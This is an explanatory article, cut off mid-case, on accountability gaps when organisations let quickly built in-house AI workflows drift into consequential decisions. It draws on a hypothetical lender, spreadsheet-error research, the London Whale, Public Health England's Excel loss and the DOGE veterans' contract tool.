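# Accountability for lightly tested in-house AI workflows that make consequential decisions

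## What is an in-house AI workflow, and when does it decide?

An in-house AI workflow is a chain of prompts, AI model calls, data look-ups and actions that an organisation assembles for its own use, usually on top of a general-purpose model bought from an outside company. Lenders, employers, grant-makers and government agencies can build one in days. Many workflows do minor work, such as sorting mail or tidying notes. Others help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a contract or a benefit. A bank would normally have someone critically examine a new credit model before relying on it, but a workflow that one employee put together in a week may get no such examination. Accountability becomes a problem when the workflow gets a case wrong and nobody is able, or required, to explain the decision.

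### Models, prompts, workflows and agents

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. Its developer trains it on very large collections of writing. A prompt is the text that a person or another program sends to the model. It contains instructions and often material such as a letter or a payslip. Because the model is general-purpose, a few paragraphs of instructions can set it up to extract income figures or write letters.

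Using a prompt makes a workflow quick to build, but it also removes the need to collect data that could be used for testing. A statistician building a conventional credit score has to gather past loans with known outcomes and fit a formula to them, so the material for a test exists from the start. Someone writing a prompt needs no such data and can stop after seeing a few sensible answers.

A multi-step workflow joins several model calls to ordinary software, with the output of one step feeding the next. In the simplest kind, the builder fixes the order of the steps in advance. An AI agent chooses and carries out steps with software tools, such as a database search or an e-mail account. *Building Effective AI Agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, makes the same distinction between workflows, which follow predefined code paths, and agents, which control their own process and adapt to what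 they find. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a wider definition, under which an agent is any compound software system that contains an AI model and takes actions in an environment. Under that definition, a fixed sequence that changes a customer's account is also an agent. In-house workflows include both fixed sequences and systems that choose their own steps, and some contain an agent as one step.

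The difference matters for testing, since a builder can list the routes through a fixed sequence, while an agent may take a route that no test covered. But it is a poor way to judge the stakes, because even a fixed sequence can refuse a mortgage, and an agent may only fetch documents for a person who decides.

### A lender's hardship workflow

Suppose an analyst at a lender builds, in one week, a workflow for hardship requests. These come from borrowers who have lost a job or fallen ill and want to pause or reduce their payments. The workflow has five steps:

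1. A language model reads the borrower's request and any attachments.
2. A second prompt extracts the borrower's income.
3. Ordinary code looks up the account, including the balance and any arrears.
4. A third prompt applies the lender's hardship policy to these facts.
5. A fourth prompt drafts the decision.

The analyst tests the workflow on 30 past cases, and it gets them all right. The lender then uses it for 2,000 requests a month. The lender is hypothetical, but its tools are ordinary.

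Each step uses the previous step's output without checking it. If step two treats a weekly wage as a monthly one, step four applies the right rule to the wrong number, and step five puts the result in a letter that looks like any other.

If the lender had bought a finished hardship product, it would have had a supplier bound by a contract, some documentation, and perhaps other customers or an outside tester who had already found faults. From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers of tools sold for decisions in areas such as lending, hiring and housing to tell their customers the intended uses, the known harmful uses, the kinds of training data and the known limitations. They must also supply instructions for monitoring and human review, and give notice of material updates. But the law's definition of a developer excludes anyone who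 builds such a tool for internal purposes and does not offer it to others. The lender would still have duties to its borrowers as the user of its in-house tool, but no developer would have a duty to document where the tool fails.

The lender has a contract with the language model's supplier. But the supplier's documentation typically covers the model in general, so the analyst can learn little from it about how the model handles hardship letters.

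Buying a workflow instead of building one does not by itself solve the problem of light testing. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the US banking agencies issued in April 2026, warns that vendors may withhold a product's code, data or methodology, but still treats validation of the product as important. An organisation that builds its own workflow has the advantage that it can read every prompt and change it the same day. However, the bought-in model underneath is as closed to the analyst as any vendor's product.

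### Testing and validation

The 30-case trial is a test by the builder. Validation goes beyond the builder's own testing to assess whether a system works for its intended use and where it fails. The Federal Reserve guidance draws the same distinction. It treats testing as part of development, when the people who made a model, perhaps together with its users, check that it performs as intended. Validation generally comes before first use, and it assesses the model's reliability and limitations and clarifies what the model is fit for. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. The guidance is for statistical models and excludes generative and agentic AI, but the distinction between testing and validation does not depend on the technology.

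This distinction shows how much the lender's trial left untested. The analyst chose the cases, wrote the prompts and marked the answers. If an answer counted as "right" when it matched the staff's original decision, the trial measured agreement with past practice, including any past mistakes. A validator would check how the workflow handles a self-employed borrower, a photographed payslip, two incomes in one household, or an account look-up that returns nothing. The validator would also compare the prompt in step four with the written policy, clause by clause, and ask which requests the workflow should never handle. Thirty correct answers don't settle these questions, and thirty cases are too few to prove much about the error rate.

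None of this requires a separate department. According to the Federal Reserve, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the organisation is structured. A small lender could ask an experienced hardship officer and a programmer from another team to do the review, provided they had the authority to stop the launch.

### What counts as a consequential decision

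A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's or organisation's money, work, housing, health, liberty or legal position. Legal definitions are narrower. Colorado's covers decisions about consumers, a term that includes employees and job applicants, in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It would not cover a charity's loss of a grant or a small firm's loss of a contract, though either can be severe.

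Whether software has made a decision is less obvious. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes evaluation from mechanically applying a rule. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made its decision beforehand, and the till carries it out. A lettings platform that weighs a person's rental history and payment behaviour to allow or block a lease judges that person.

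The lender's workflow can make judgements in steps that look clerical. Step four only "applies policy", so the workflow might look like the till, but it produces the facts the policy needs by interpreting letters and payslips. Hardship policies also tend to contain phrases such as "temporary loss of income", which a person or the workflow has to interpret.

### Four degrees of influence

The same five steps can bear on a borrower's case in four ways, depending on what the lender does with the output:

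- The workflow informs. It summarises the request, the income and the account, and a credit officer reads the file and decides.
- The workflow ranks. It scores requests by how likely they are to qualify, and officers work from the top of the list.
- The workflow sets a default. It drafts an approval or a refusal, which takes effect unless an officer overrides it.
- The workflow acts. It sends the letter and changes the account without anyone looking first.

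The language model does not determine how much a workflow decides on its own. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. A designer can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a less capable one run alone. At the lender, changing one setting may be enough to move the workflow from supplying a default to taking an action. The model would stay the same, so there would be no model change to prompt a new test.

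Engineers have long graded automation on scales of this kind, and recent scales help describe the human's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) presents a scoring method for agents that organisations build themselves. It distinguishes a human-in-the-loop, whom the system needs for every action, from a human-on-the-loop, who can intervene while the system acts. A default can take either form. An officer who must click "approve" on each letter is in the loop, while an officer who can stop letters that otherwise go out at five o'clock is on the loop.

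These scales leave out the borrower, however. Feng and colleagues build theirs around the user, the person or system that asks the agent to do something, which at the lender is a member of staff. Liu and colleagues score twelve dimensions, including whether an action is reversible and how many people it could harm. Whether a system makes credit decisions is on a separate checklist, which affects the controls they recommend but not the risk tier they calculate. A lender could describe its agent's autonomy exactly without asking how much of each refusal came from the workflow.

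Even the lower degrees can affect the outcome. A summary that omits a doctor's letter leaves the officer to decide without it, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of agent definitions, mentions over-reliance as a risk at the first level of autonomy. Ranking can amount to rejection. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that an employer's system may reject an application that scores below a set threshold before a recruiter can review it. Even without a threshold, if officers only have time for the top 500 requests, the ranking determines the outcome for number 501.

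### Why a default can amount to a decision

When a workflow's output is only a default, a person still has the power to decide. Whether the person uses that power is a question of fact, and regulators and courts have started to treat it that way.

Under the UK rules, a decision is solely automated if no human had meaningful involvement in it. According to the ICO draft, involvement counts only if the reviewer looks at the case before the decision takes effect, considers the relevant data, understands the system's limits and has real authority to change the result. Each person's case needs this review, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system does not count either, so the lender could not point to its analyst as the human in the process. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output".

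The best-known court case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the score was itself an automated decision if it played a determining role in whether credit was granted. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

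The Court was also concerned that the score would go unexplained. If the bank alone had counted as the decision-maker, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank would generally have lacked the information to do so.

The ruling has limits as a guide to in-house tools. As a commentary in the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it accepted the referring court's account of how strong the banks' reliance was. It also involved two companies, whereas a lender using its own tool is a single company. The same pattern can still occur within one firm. The officer who signs the refusal may not know how the workflow reached it, and the analyst who knows the prompts may never see the case.

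There is some evidence that organisations misjudge whether their workflows are making decisions. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) draws on talks with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concludes that many of those automating recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions, and that many of them did not consider that automated decision-making was taking place. The ICO did not audit the employers or publish a count in its summary, and the employers were volunteers, so the finding cannot show how common the mistake is. Volunteers are also unlikely to be the most careless employers.

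The lender could drift the same way. Reading 2,000 requests a month properly, at 15 minutes each, would take 500 hours, roughly the work of three full-time staff. At two minutes each, it would take about 67 hours. Much of the saving that justifies the workflow comes from that difference. A low override rate would not show whether officers were reading the files, since the rate would also be low if they approved the workflow's decisions without opening them.

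### Accountability and how it fails

People often call an organisation "accountable" as a compliment, meaning that it behaves openly and responsibly. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue. He distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which someone can hold someone else to account. The mechanism is more useful here because one can check whether it exists.

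Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify what it did. The forum, such as a manager, court, auditor or parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because it separates being held to account from merely providing information, even if nobody imposes a sanction. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and can come from someone other than the forum, so an ombudsman with no power to punish can still count as a forum.

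Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition also applies to a private lender. It requires all of its elements, so if any one is missing, there is an accountability gap, meaning that nobody can be made to explain a decision, defend it and face consequences for it.

Outsiders can easily identify the lender, but it may be unclear who made the decision. The analyst built a drafting aid, a manager allowed its use, an officer's name is on the letter, and another company runs the model. Unless the lender has named an owner, each can truthfully say that someone else made the decision.

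If the lender kept no record of the income figure from step two or the version of the prompt used in step four, nobody can explain the refusal. The reason given in the letter comes from step five and may not match what happened in step four.

A forum may be missing because the people who could act as one do not know there is anything to question. A borrower who believes a loan officer weighed the request has no reason to ask about the software, and a risk committee cannot examine a workflow that nobody reported to it. Publishing the prompts would not fill this gap because, as Bovens notes, transparency does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum.

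Or only the consequence may be missing. The borrower complains, and an officer finds the misread wage, apologises and grants the relief. But nobody is responsible for correcting step two, so the workflow handles the next request with step two unchanged.

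## How do untested tools end up making decisions?

The analyst's workflow can end up deciding the lender's hardship requests without anyone choosing to give software that role, through a series of small changes that each look sensible to the people making them. Some of these changes usually involve shadow IT, which is software that staff use or build without the knowledge or approval of those responsible for technology and risk. When that software is AI, it is called shadow AI. Organisations have had the same problem with spreadsheets that office staff built to save time. A few ended up being used to measure a bank's trading risk or handle a country's epidemic figures.

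### The route from aid to decision-maker

The workflow starts as a prompt that the analyst writes to summarise hardship letters and that only they use. The inventory, the organisation's list of the models and AI workflows it uses, should include this prompt. But staff report things they think of as systems, and a prompt saved in a chat window doesn't feel like one. Purchasing checks don't catch it either, because the lender already pays for the language model, or the subscription is cheap enough to go on an expense claim. The omission does little harm at this stage, since the analyst still reads every letter.

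Then two colleagues ask for a copy. The analyst adds the account look-up and the policy step so that they don't have to paste anything in, and the aid becomes a shared tool whose new users didn't build it and don't know its weak spots. Someone other than the builder should now have to approve it. But suppose the lender's validation team needs six weeks for a review and has ten reviews waiting. The workflow took one week to build, and borrowers are waiting for answers. A manager in that position will look for a way round the queue. If the lender only reviews tools that make decisions, the manager can skip the review by labelling the workflow a "productivity aid". The label is accurate at that point, because officers still decide every case.

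Over the next few months the team comes to rely on the tool. The manager plans staffing around it, and officers stop opening the attachments because the summaries have been fine so far. Change control, the procedure for reviewing alterations before they take effect, doesn't catch this because it normally covers code, prompts and settings, and only the officers' use of the output has changed. The lender would notice only if someone periodically asked the officers what they use the tool for and compared their answers with the description on file.

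At a busy month-end, the manager arranges for drafted refusals to go out at five o'clock unless an officer stops them. This time someone has changed a setting, which change control could catch, but productivity aids often aren't subject to change control. The tool now refuses people by default, although its approval didn't cover that use.

Finally the analyst takes another job. The analyst built the workflow, but nobody was ever named as its owner, the person who answers for its purpose, performance and withdrawal. An inventory entry naming an owner would have forced a handover. Without one, the analyst leaves without passing on the reasons behind each prompt. When the supplier retires the language model that the workflow uses, a colleague who has never seen the 30 test cases picks a replacement.

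### What research on spreadsheets found

Research on spreadsheets gives a good reason not to rely on the analyst's own opinion of the workflow, which would probably be favorable and sincere. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), by Raymond Panko, a business school professor at the University of Hawaii, pools 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets working alone. On average, they got 3.9% of cells wrong. Programmers do about as well, with errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code across four large collections of industrial data.

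Even a rate that low can make a result unreliable when it depends on a long chain of cells. If each of *n* cells in a chain has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100 cells, that is about 63% at an error rate of 1% and about 98% at 3.9%. The same arithmetic applies to the lender's much shorter workflow. If each of its five steps were right 98% of the time, about 190 of the 2,000 requests a month would contain at least one error.

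Inspections of working spreadsheets fit this picture. Panko counts 85 that auditors and researchers inspected intensively, often for days each, and they found errors in 94% of them. However, commercial auditing firms did most of the inspections, and the spreadsheets clients send them may not be typical. An error also doesn't necessarily make a spreadsheet's answer seriously wrong, although *Development and Experimentation of a Software Tool for Identifying High Risk Spreadsheets* (2016) cites studies in which up to 90% of audited models had at least one material error.

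The error rate per cell is also in dispute. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) contrasts Panko's earlier estimate of 5.2%, for 43 working spreadsheets, with a later study that found errors in only 1.79% of formulas across 50 spreadsheets from a bank, a college, consulting firms and other places. The later study also found that one mistake typically spread over about ten cells, presumably through copying, so errors cluster and the simple formula overstates how fast the risk grows. Even at the lower rate, a typical corporate file with thousands of formulas contains many errors.

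Checking helps less than people expect. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, reviewers found on average about 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet. In one of the studies Panko describes, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% found the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. People are particularly bad at noticing omissions, such as a cost the builder forgot to include. An analyst writing a prompt could similarly leave out an exception in the hardship policy, and a colleague reading the prompt would see only sensible instructions.

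Experience makes surprisingly little difference to error rates. In an experiment reported in Panko's earlier *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), error rates did not differ significantly between undergraduates, business students with little or no experience of building spreadsheets, and business students with at least 250 hours of it. Working together seems to help more. In one experiment, people building alone got 4.6% of cells wrong, while groups of three got 1.0% wrong, though there were only 15 such groups. Deadlines probably increase errors. Panko reproduces estimates from research on human error in which moderately high stress multiplies the usual error rate by five for experienced staff doing work that needs judgement, and by ten for novices.

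According to Panko, builders feel so sure because they know which errors they caught but not how many they missed. Every correction adds to their confidence, and the errors they missed don't reduce it.

These percentages describe people typing formulas, so they can't be used as estimates for language models, which make different mistakes. The findings about people are more useful, because an analyst who writes prompts is as likely as a spreadsheet builder to forget something, miss it on re-reading and feel confident afterwards.

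### The London Whale

Review by specialists does not always make a hastily built tool reliable. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase made a trading loss that Fortune's *Damn Excel* (2013) puts at $6.2 billion. The bank's Chief Investment Office had bought and sold credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay, and its positions were so large that the affair became known as the "London Whale". The office measured the risk of these positions by value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for instance on one trading day in twenty. The bank set a limit on VaR.

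In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit four days in a row, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (2019), a case study by Andrew Metrick. On 30 January it switched to a new VaR model, and its reported VaR immediately fell by about half.

The new model was built in-house by a "quantitative expert, mathematician and model developer", according to the report of the bank's own task force, which James Kwak quotes in *The Importance of Excel* (2013). The model ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets, and somebody had to copy data from one to the next by hand.

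One formula in the spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the modeller had meant to divide it by their average. The sum is twice the average, so the result was half what it should have been. The task force concluded that the error had probably halved the model's measure of volatility and so lowered VaR.

Unlike shadow IT, this tool was known to the people responsible for checking it. The bank's Model Review Group examined it, noticed the manual copying and a few other problems, and approved it, but said the office should automate the model and fix another significant flaw. The flaw was that the model gave rarely traded products the same price from one day to the next, which made them look steadier than they were. After the losses, the group found several more errors, including the one in the formula, and learned that the office had never automated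 the model.

The spreadsheet experiments suggest that a careful reviewer can miss a formula. The approval is harder to excuse, because the group had already identified work that needed doing. The model went into use before anyone had done that work, and the office could keep using it even if the work was never finished. A lender that approves a hardship workflow "subject to" better handling of payslips runs the same risk unless the approval expires on a fixed date.

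Kwak argues that if the mistake had doubled the volatility instead of halving it, VaR would have gone up, the traders would have had to cut their positions, and the bank's experts would have taken the model apart to see why. Because the actual mistake let the traders carry on, nobody had a reason to look. Errors that suit a tool's users therefore tend to survive. The lender would drop a workflow within a week if it added an hour of work to every request, but might keep one for years if it refused requests slightly too readily.

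Other failures besides the spreadsheet contributed to the loss. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) says that the Chief Investment Office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems were poor, and that scrutiny of the office did not keep pace. The bank also returned to its old VaR model after finding that the new one was faulty. The formula may not explain the whole drop in VaR, since the unchanging prices also lowered it.

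### Public Health England's missing cases

A tool can also fail even when its formulas are correct. In autumn 2020, laboratories in England reported positive Covid-19 tests every day to Public Health England, a government agency. The agency combined the results and passed them to contact tracers, who asked infected people whom they had met and told those contacts to isolate. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (2020), by Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber, explains that one part of the process used an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows. When the data exceeded that limit, the cases beyond the last row were left out.

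Between 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 cases went missing in this way, about 15% to 20% of all cases in England at the time. An estimated 48,000 of their recent contacts did not hear from tracers promptly. The agency discovered the problem overnight on 2 October and had sent tracers all the missing cases by 1am. But when the health secretary, Matt Hancock, reported to Parliament, tracers had reached only 51% of those cases, according to Digital Health's *Investigation launched after IT error misses thousands of Covid-19 cases* (2020).

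The infected people had received their test results as usual, so they had little reason to think anything was wrong, and their contacts didn't know that they were contacts. Complaints therefore could not have exposed the fault. Someone could have found it by comparing the number of cases going into the process with the number coming out.

Fetzer and Graeber used the error as a natural experiment. The missing cases were spread unevenly over 315 local areas, apparently by chance, so they could compare areas that had lost many cases with areas that had lost few. They estimate that late tracing was associated with about 127,000 to 185,000 extra infections and about 1,500 to 2,050 extra deaths. They advise against taking the sizes of these estimates at face value, because infections spread between areas and epidemics don't grow linearly. The evidence for substantial harm is stronger than the evidence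 for any particular number.

This failure would have been hard to catch through change control, because the file format hadn't changed and only the number of cases had grown. AI workflows have similar limits. A language model can take in only so much text at once, and some software cuts off whatever doesn't fit. A workflow that handles two-page letters well may lose the last pages of a long medical file and still write a fluent summary.

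### Controls on spreadsheets, and which ones carry over

Firms that wanted to control their spreadsheets first had to find them. They ran discovery scans, which search shared drives for spreadsheet files and record features such as the number of formulas or links to other files. Panko cites a scan of departmental servers in two organisations that found 65,806 spreadsheets, with an average of more than 4,000 formulas each.

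Prompts are harder to scan for than spreadsheets, which are files of a recognisable type. A prompt may sit in a personal chat account, a browser extension or the settings page of an outside service, so the lender would have to look for traces such as network traffic to AI companies, the access keys that let programs call a model, subscriptions on expense claims, or the list of agents on a platform it already manages. Agents are somewhat easier to find than private prompts, because an agent needs a login to change a customer's account and the lender controls those logins. A scan would still miss an employee who pastes letters into a chatbot on a private phone.

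No firm can inspect 65,806 spreadsheets closely, so the next job was tiering, which means sorting tools by risk and spending the most effort on the riskiest. *Development and Experimentation of a Software Tool for Identifying High Risk Spreadsheets* describes an attempt to automate part of this sorting for auditors. The same principle applies to AI workflows, but the signs of risk are different. A spreadsheet with thousands of linked formulas is at least plausibly risky, whereas the length of a prompt is a poor guide, because three sentences can be enough to get a mortgage refused and a very long prompt may only tidy up meeting notes. The lender would have to sort its workflows by materiality, meaning how much depends on the output, and somebody would have to ask the people who use them, because a scan can't measure that.

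Firms also locked important spreadsheets. Staff worked from an approved copy with protected formulas and had to request any changes. The lender can do the same with its prompts, keeping the approved text in one place with a record of every edit. It can also stay on one version of the language model, if the supplier allows it, until the supplier withdraws that version. Locking guarantees less here than it did with spreadsheets, because a language model may answer the same letter differently on two occasions, whereas a locked formula always gives the same answer to the same numbers. An agent's behaviour also depends on the web pages, databases and e-mails it reads, and the lender can't lock all of those.

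Some of the simplest spreadsheet advice transfers best to AI workflows. *Modeling Risk*, published by GARP, a professional association for risk managers, suggests separating input data from calculated values, reducing manual copying and pasting, and linking spreadsheets directly to their data sources. In the hardship workflow, that would mean fetching the balance directly from the account system, doing the arithmetic in ordinary code, and using the language model only for the parts that need language. *Importance of Excel to the financial system*, from the chartered accountants' body ICAEW, points to 20 principles for good spreadsheet practice that ICAEW drew up for its members.

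An auditor can check a spreadsheet cell by cell, following the formulas from the inputs to the total, and find the one that divides by the wrong number. This doesn't work for a prompt, because reading it doesn't reveal what a model will do with it. A reviewer has to run the workflow on many cases and look at the results, which takes more work than having one expert read through a file.

### How common are unapproved AI tools?

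Most of the figures in circulation come from surveys paid for by companies that sell AI products. One of the larger ones is a Harris Poll of 685 chief information officers, the executives in charge of a company's technology, paid for by Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be at most about 4 percentage points, but sampling error is the smallest of the survey's problems. Shadow AI is, by definition, AI that the people responsible for technology don't know about, so a chief information officer can say whether the company keeps an inventory of its AI tools, or whether an incident has come to light, but can only guess how many tools are missing from the inventory.

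A survey's wording matters as much as its sample. In September 2026 the technology site TechRadar published *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, by Christian Cawley. The headline adds that the agents affected the firms' business or customers. "Gone rogue" might mean that an agent deleted a database or that it sent a customer a badly worded e-mail. A firm where one agent out of 500 went rogue counts the same as a firm where all of them did. The headline figure also doesn't separate shadow AI, meaning agents that staff built without permission, from approved agents, so it is evidence that firms have had trouble with agents but weak evidence about shadow AI.

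It is hard even to tell in which direction such surveys err. A company that sells tools for controlling AI benefits from alarming answers and can choose questions that produce them. But executives who don't know what their staff are doing will report too little. Employers like those the ICO spoke to, who did not realise that their software was probably making decisions, would add to the undercount by answering "no" in good faith.

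Anonymous questions to the staff themselves would be more accurate, especially questions about particular acts, such as "In the past month, did you use an AI tool to help decide a customer's request?" A scan would be better still, like the one that counted spreadsheets on servers instead of asking managers how many they had. Vendor surveys support only the weaker conclusion that firms using agents should expect some of them to cause trouble. The lender can't learn from those surveys how many unapproved workflows it has or how many affect customers.

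### The case for letting staff build

If organisations forbade people without specialist training from building their own tools, those people would have to wait for a programmer or do without. Kwak calls Excel one of the most important applications ever made because it lets them analyse large amounts of data and watch what happens as they change it. Some of the people who fix other people's spreadsheets would still welcome a ban. One reader of Kwak's article, a software engineer, wrote that programming should be left to professionals.

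Speed also benefits customers. A borrower who has just lost a job may miss a payment while the lender spends a year specifying a proper system. The person who does the work also often knows things a distant developer would get wrong, for example that a seasonal worker's payslips look alarming every January. This knowledge matters for accuracy. In one experiment Panko describes, 45% of the errors were errors of logic, which included misunderstanding the subject as well as faulty mathematics, while 23% were slips such as typing errors or pointing to the wrong cell.

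Staff-built tools are also an easy way to find out what an organisation needs. Another of Kwak's readers, who made a living replacing overgrown spreadsheets with professional software, said the spreadsheets usually served as "a pretty decent spec". Most experiments lead nowhere, and an organisation loses little by abandoning a prompt after a week. The few tools that colleagues keep asking for show where proper development would be worthwhile.

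A ban would also make the inventory less complete. Staff who expect punishment for using a helpful tool will stop mentioning it, and the lender will know less about its own decisions. An amnesty for staff who register tools they have built would probably uncover more.

None of these benefits requires an untested tool to decide cases. The analyst can build the hardship workflow in a week, try it on old requests and learn from the results without it refusing any borrower. The argument for tolerance is strong for personal aids and experiments, but it weakens once officers stop reading the files. By then the lender has also collected months of real requests and outcomes, so it can no longer claim to lack test data.

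## What happened in the two best-documented cases?

The lender's hardship workflow drifts into deciding cases over many months, but in two US government cases in 2025 this took only a few weeks. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, a software engineer wrote prompts to pick out contracts the department could cancel. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship, museums and archives, a government employee asked ChatGPT which grants had to do with diversity. Both men worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body that President Trump created in January 2025. An executive order of 26 February had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants, and both men were working to that deadline.

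Outsiders can reconstruct both cases in unusual detail. A source gave reporters the VA tool's code and the list of contracts it had flagged. In the other case, people who lost grants sued and obtained e-mails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

### The veterans' contract tool

Sahil Lavingia had nearly 15 years' experience as a software engineer but no formal training in AI and no background in health care or government. According to a June 2025 ProPublica investigation, he started at the VA on 17 March 2025 and finished the first version of the tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. Lavingia said there were 90,000 contracts, too many for anyone to review by hand in the time allowed. The department puts the number at 76,000.

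The tool processed each contract in two passes. A language model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel. On both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words. In *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to "Munch" Contracts Related to Veterans' Health* (2025), ProPublica notes that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for.

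In the first pass, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes it read an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it picked up an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were in public databases, so this step didn't need a language model. The mistake would also have been easy to notice, because the 1,100 values added up to about $37 billion and anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same figure more than a thousand times.

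For the second pass, Lavingia told the model to flag anything that did not directly support patient care. He didn't explain how the department works, which contracts the law requires, or what he meant by "core medical/benefits". The model flagged several contracts for office internet services, one of them because it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". But the prompt's opening lines exempt "healthcare IT infrastructure directly supporting patient care", which could be read to include or exclude an internet connection. Those lines appear in the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*.

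Lavingia also listed jobs that the department's own staff could supposedly take over, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts for that reason. The model had no information about the department's hiring freeze. Lavingia later acknowledged that the freeze prevented the department from hiring people for these jobs, and that contractors might do some of them better.

The tool produced an answer even when information was missing. For one contract, the model entered "not found" in every field and still labeled it "munchable", on the assumption that the work was administrative. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

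Lavingia tested the tool to some extent, revising the prompt after looking at earlier results. He thought one passage dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that the tool was "not being aggressive enough". ProPublica found that every clarification added in response to a past error concerned contracts the tool had failed to flag. Nobody seems to have made similar corrections for contracts it flagged wrongly, so, as with JPMorgan's spreadsheet, the errors left uncorrected were those that suited the tool's users.

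ProPublica showed the code and the flagged contracts to half a dozen experts in AI and government purchasing, and all of them called the script flawed. The reporters chose these experts, but several of the faults are obvious without expert help. Brandon Roberts, who worked on the story, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that the team could see where the tool had gone wrong because it had the results as well as the prompt. Anyone at the department with access to the results could also have compared them with the prompt before using them.

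The department did have controls on software. In a diary quoted in the blog post *Sahil Lavingia's DOGE diary*, Lavingia complains that security policies prevented him from installing Git and Python, two ordinary programming tools, on his government laptop. Those policies did not restrict what he could ask a language model to judge.

### What the department did with the list

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research and another for tools to measure and improve nursing care. The department said that it had ended nearly 600 contracts overall. Two dozen is only the number that reporters could identify, so the true figure may be much higher. However, the flags did not necessarily cause these cancellations, since the department may have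 wanted to end the contracts anyway.

Lavingia and the department both say that people made the decisions. Lavingia told ProPublica that he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top and the others below, and that no contract ended "without human review". He said that staff later corrected the wrong values, and added, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." Pete Kasperowicz, the department's press secretary, called the exercise a "commonsense precedent" and said that decisions to cancel or shrink a contract came after multiple reviews by employees, including contracting experts and senior staff.

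On this account, the tool ranked contracts and did not decide anything. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it. The department has not published its reviews, and Democrats in Congress asked for details of the cancelled contracts but did not get them. Many people inside the VA told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

Some of the evidence about rushed reviews dates from early 2025, before Lavingia arrived and before the tool existed. VA staff said that DOGE had sometimes given them very little time to defend a contract, in one case just a few hours, and an internal e-mail limited each defence to 255 characters. These demands concerned contracts that DOGE had picked out in some other way. They are a reason to doubt that staff objections carried much weight, but they don't show how anyone reviewed the tool's list.

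ProPublica mentions no deadline of a few hours and no character limit for the period after Lavingia wrote the tool. The executive order's 30-day period ended on 28 March, ten days after he finished the first version, but the department was still reviewing contracts in June. Staff may have had anywhere from almost no time to weeks to check a flagged contract.

Lavingia was more open about the tool than the department was. Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025) reports that he published the code in late March, with Elon Musk's approval, and wrote on his blog about using a language model to flag contracts. A few contractors who saw the code messaged him to ask how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them. He could explain the prompt to them, but he had no power over the decisions. The only known consequence for anyone involved was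 Lavingia's dismissal by DOGE, which resulted from a magazine interview he gave about his work and came before reporters had exposed the tool's errors.

### The prompt that sorted the humanities grants

*American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), a ruling by Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, gives the fullest account of the second case. According to the ruling, expert panels normally assess applications for NEH grants, staff make recommendations, a council that includes 26 private citizens reviews them, and the agency's chair decides. The agency hardly ever terminated a grant, and Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only "a couple" of terminations, after recipients had broken the terms. Between 1 and 3 April 2025, DOGE staff terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

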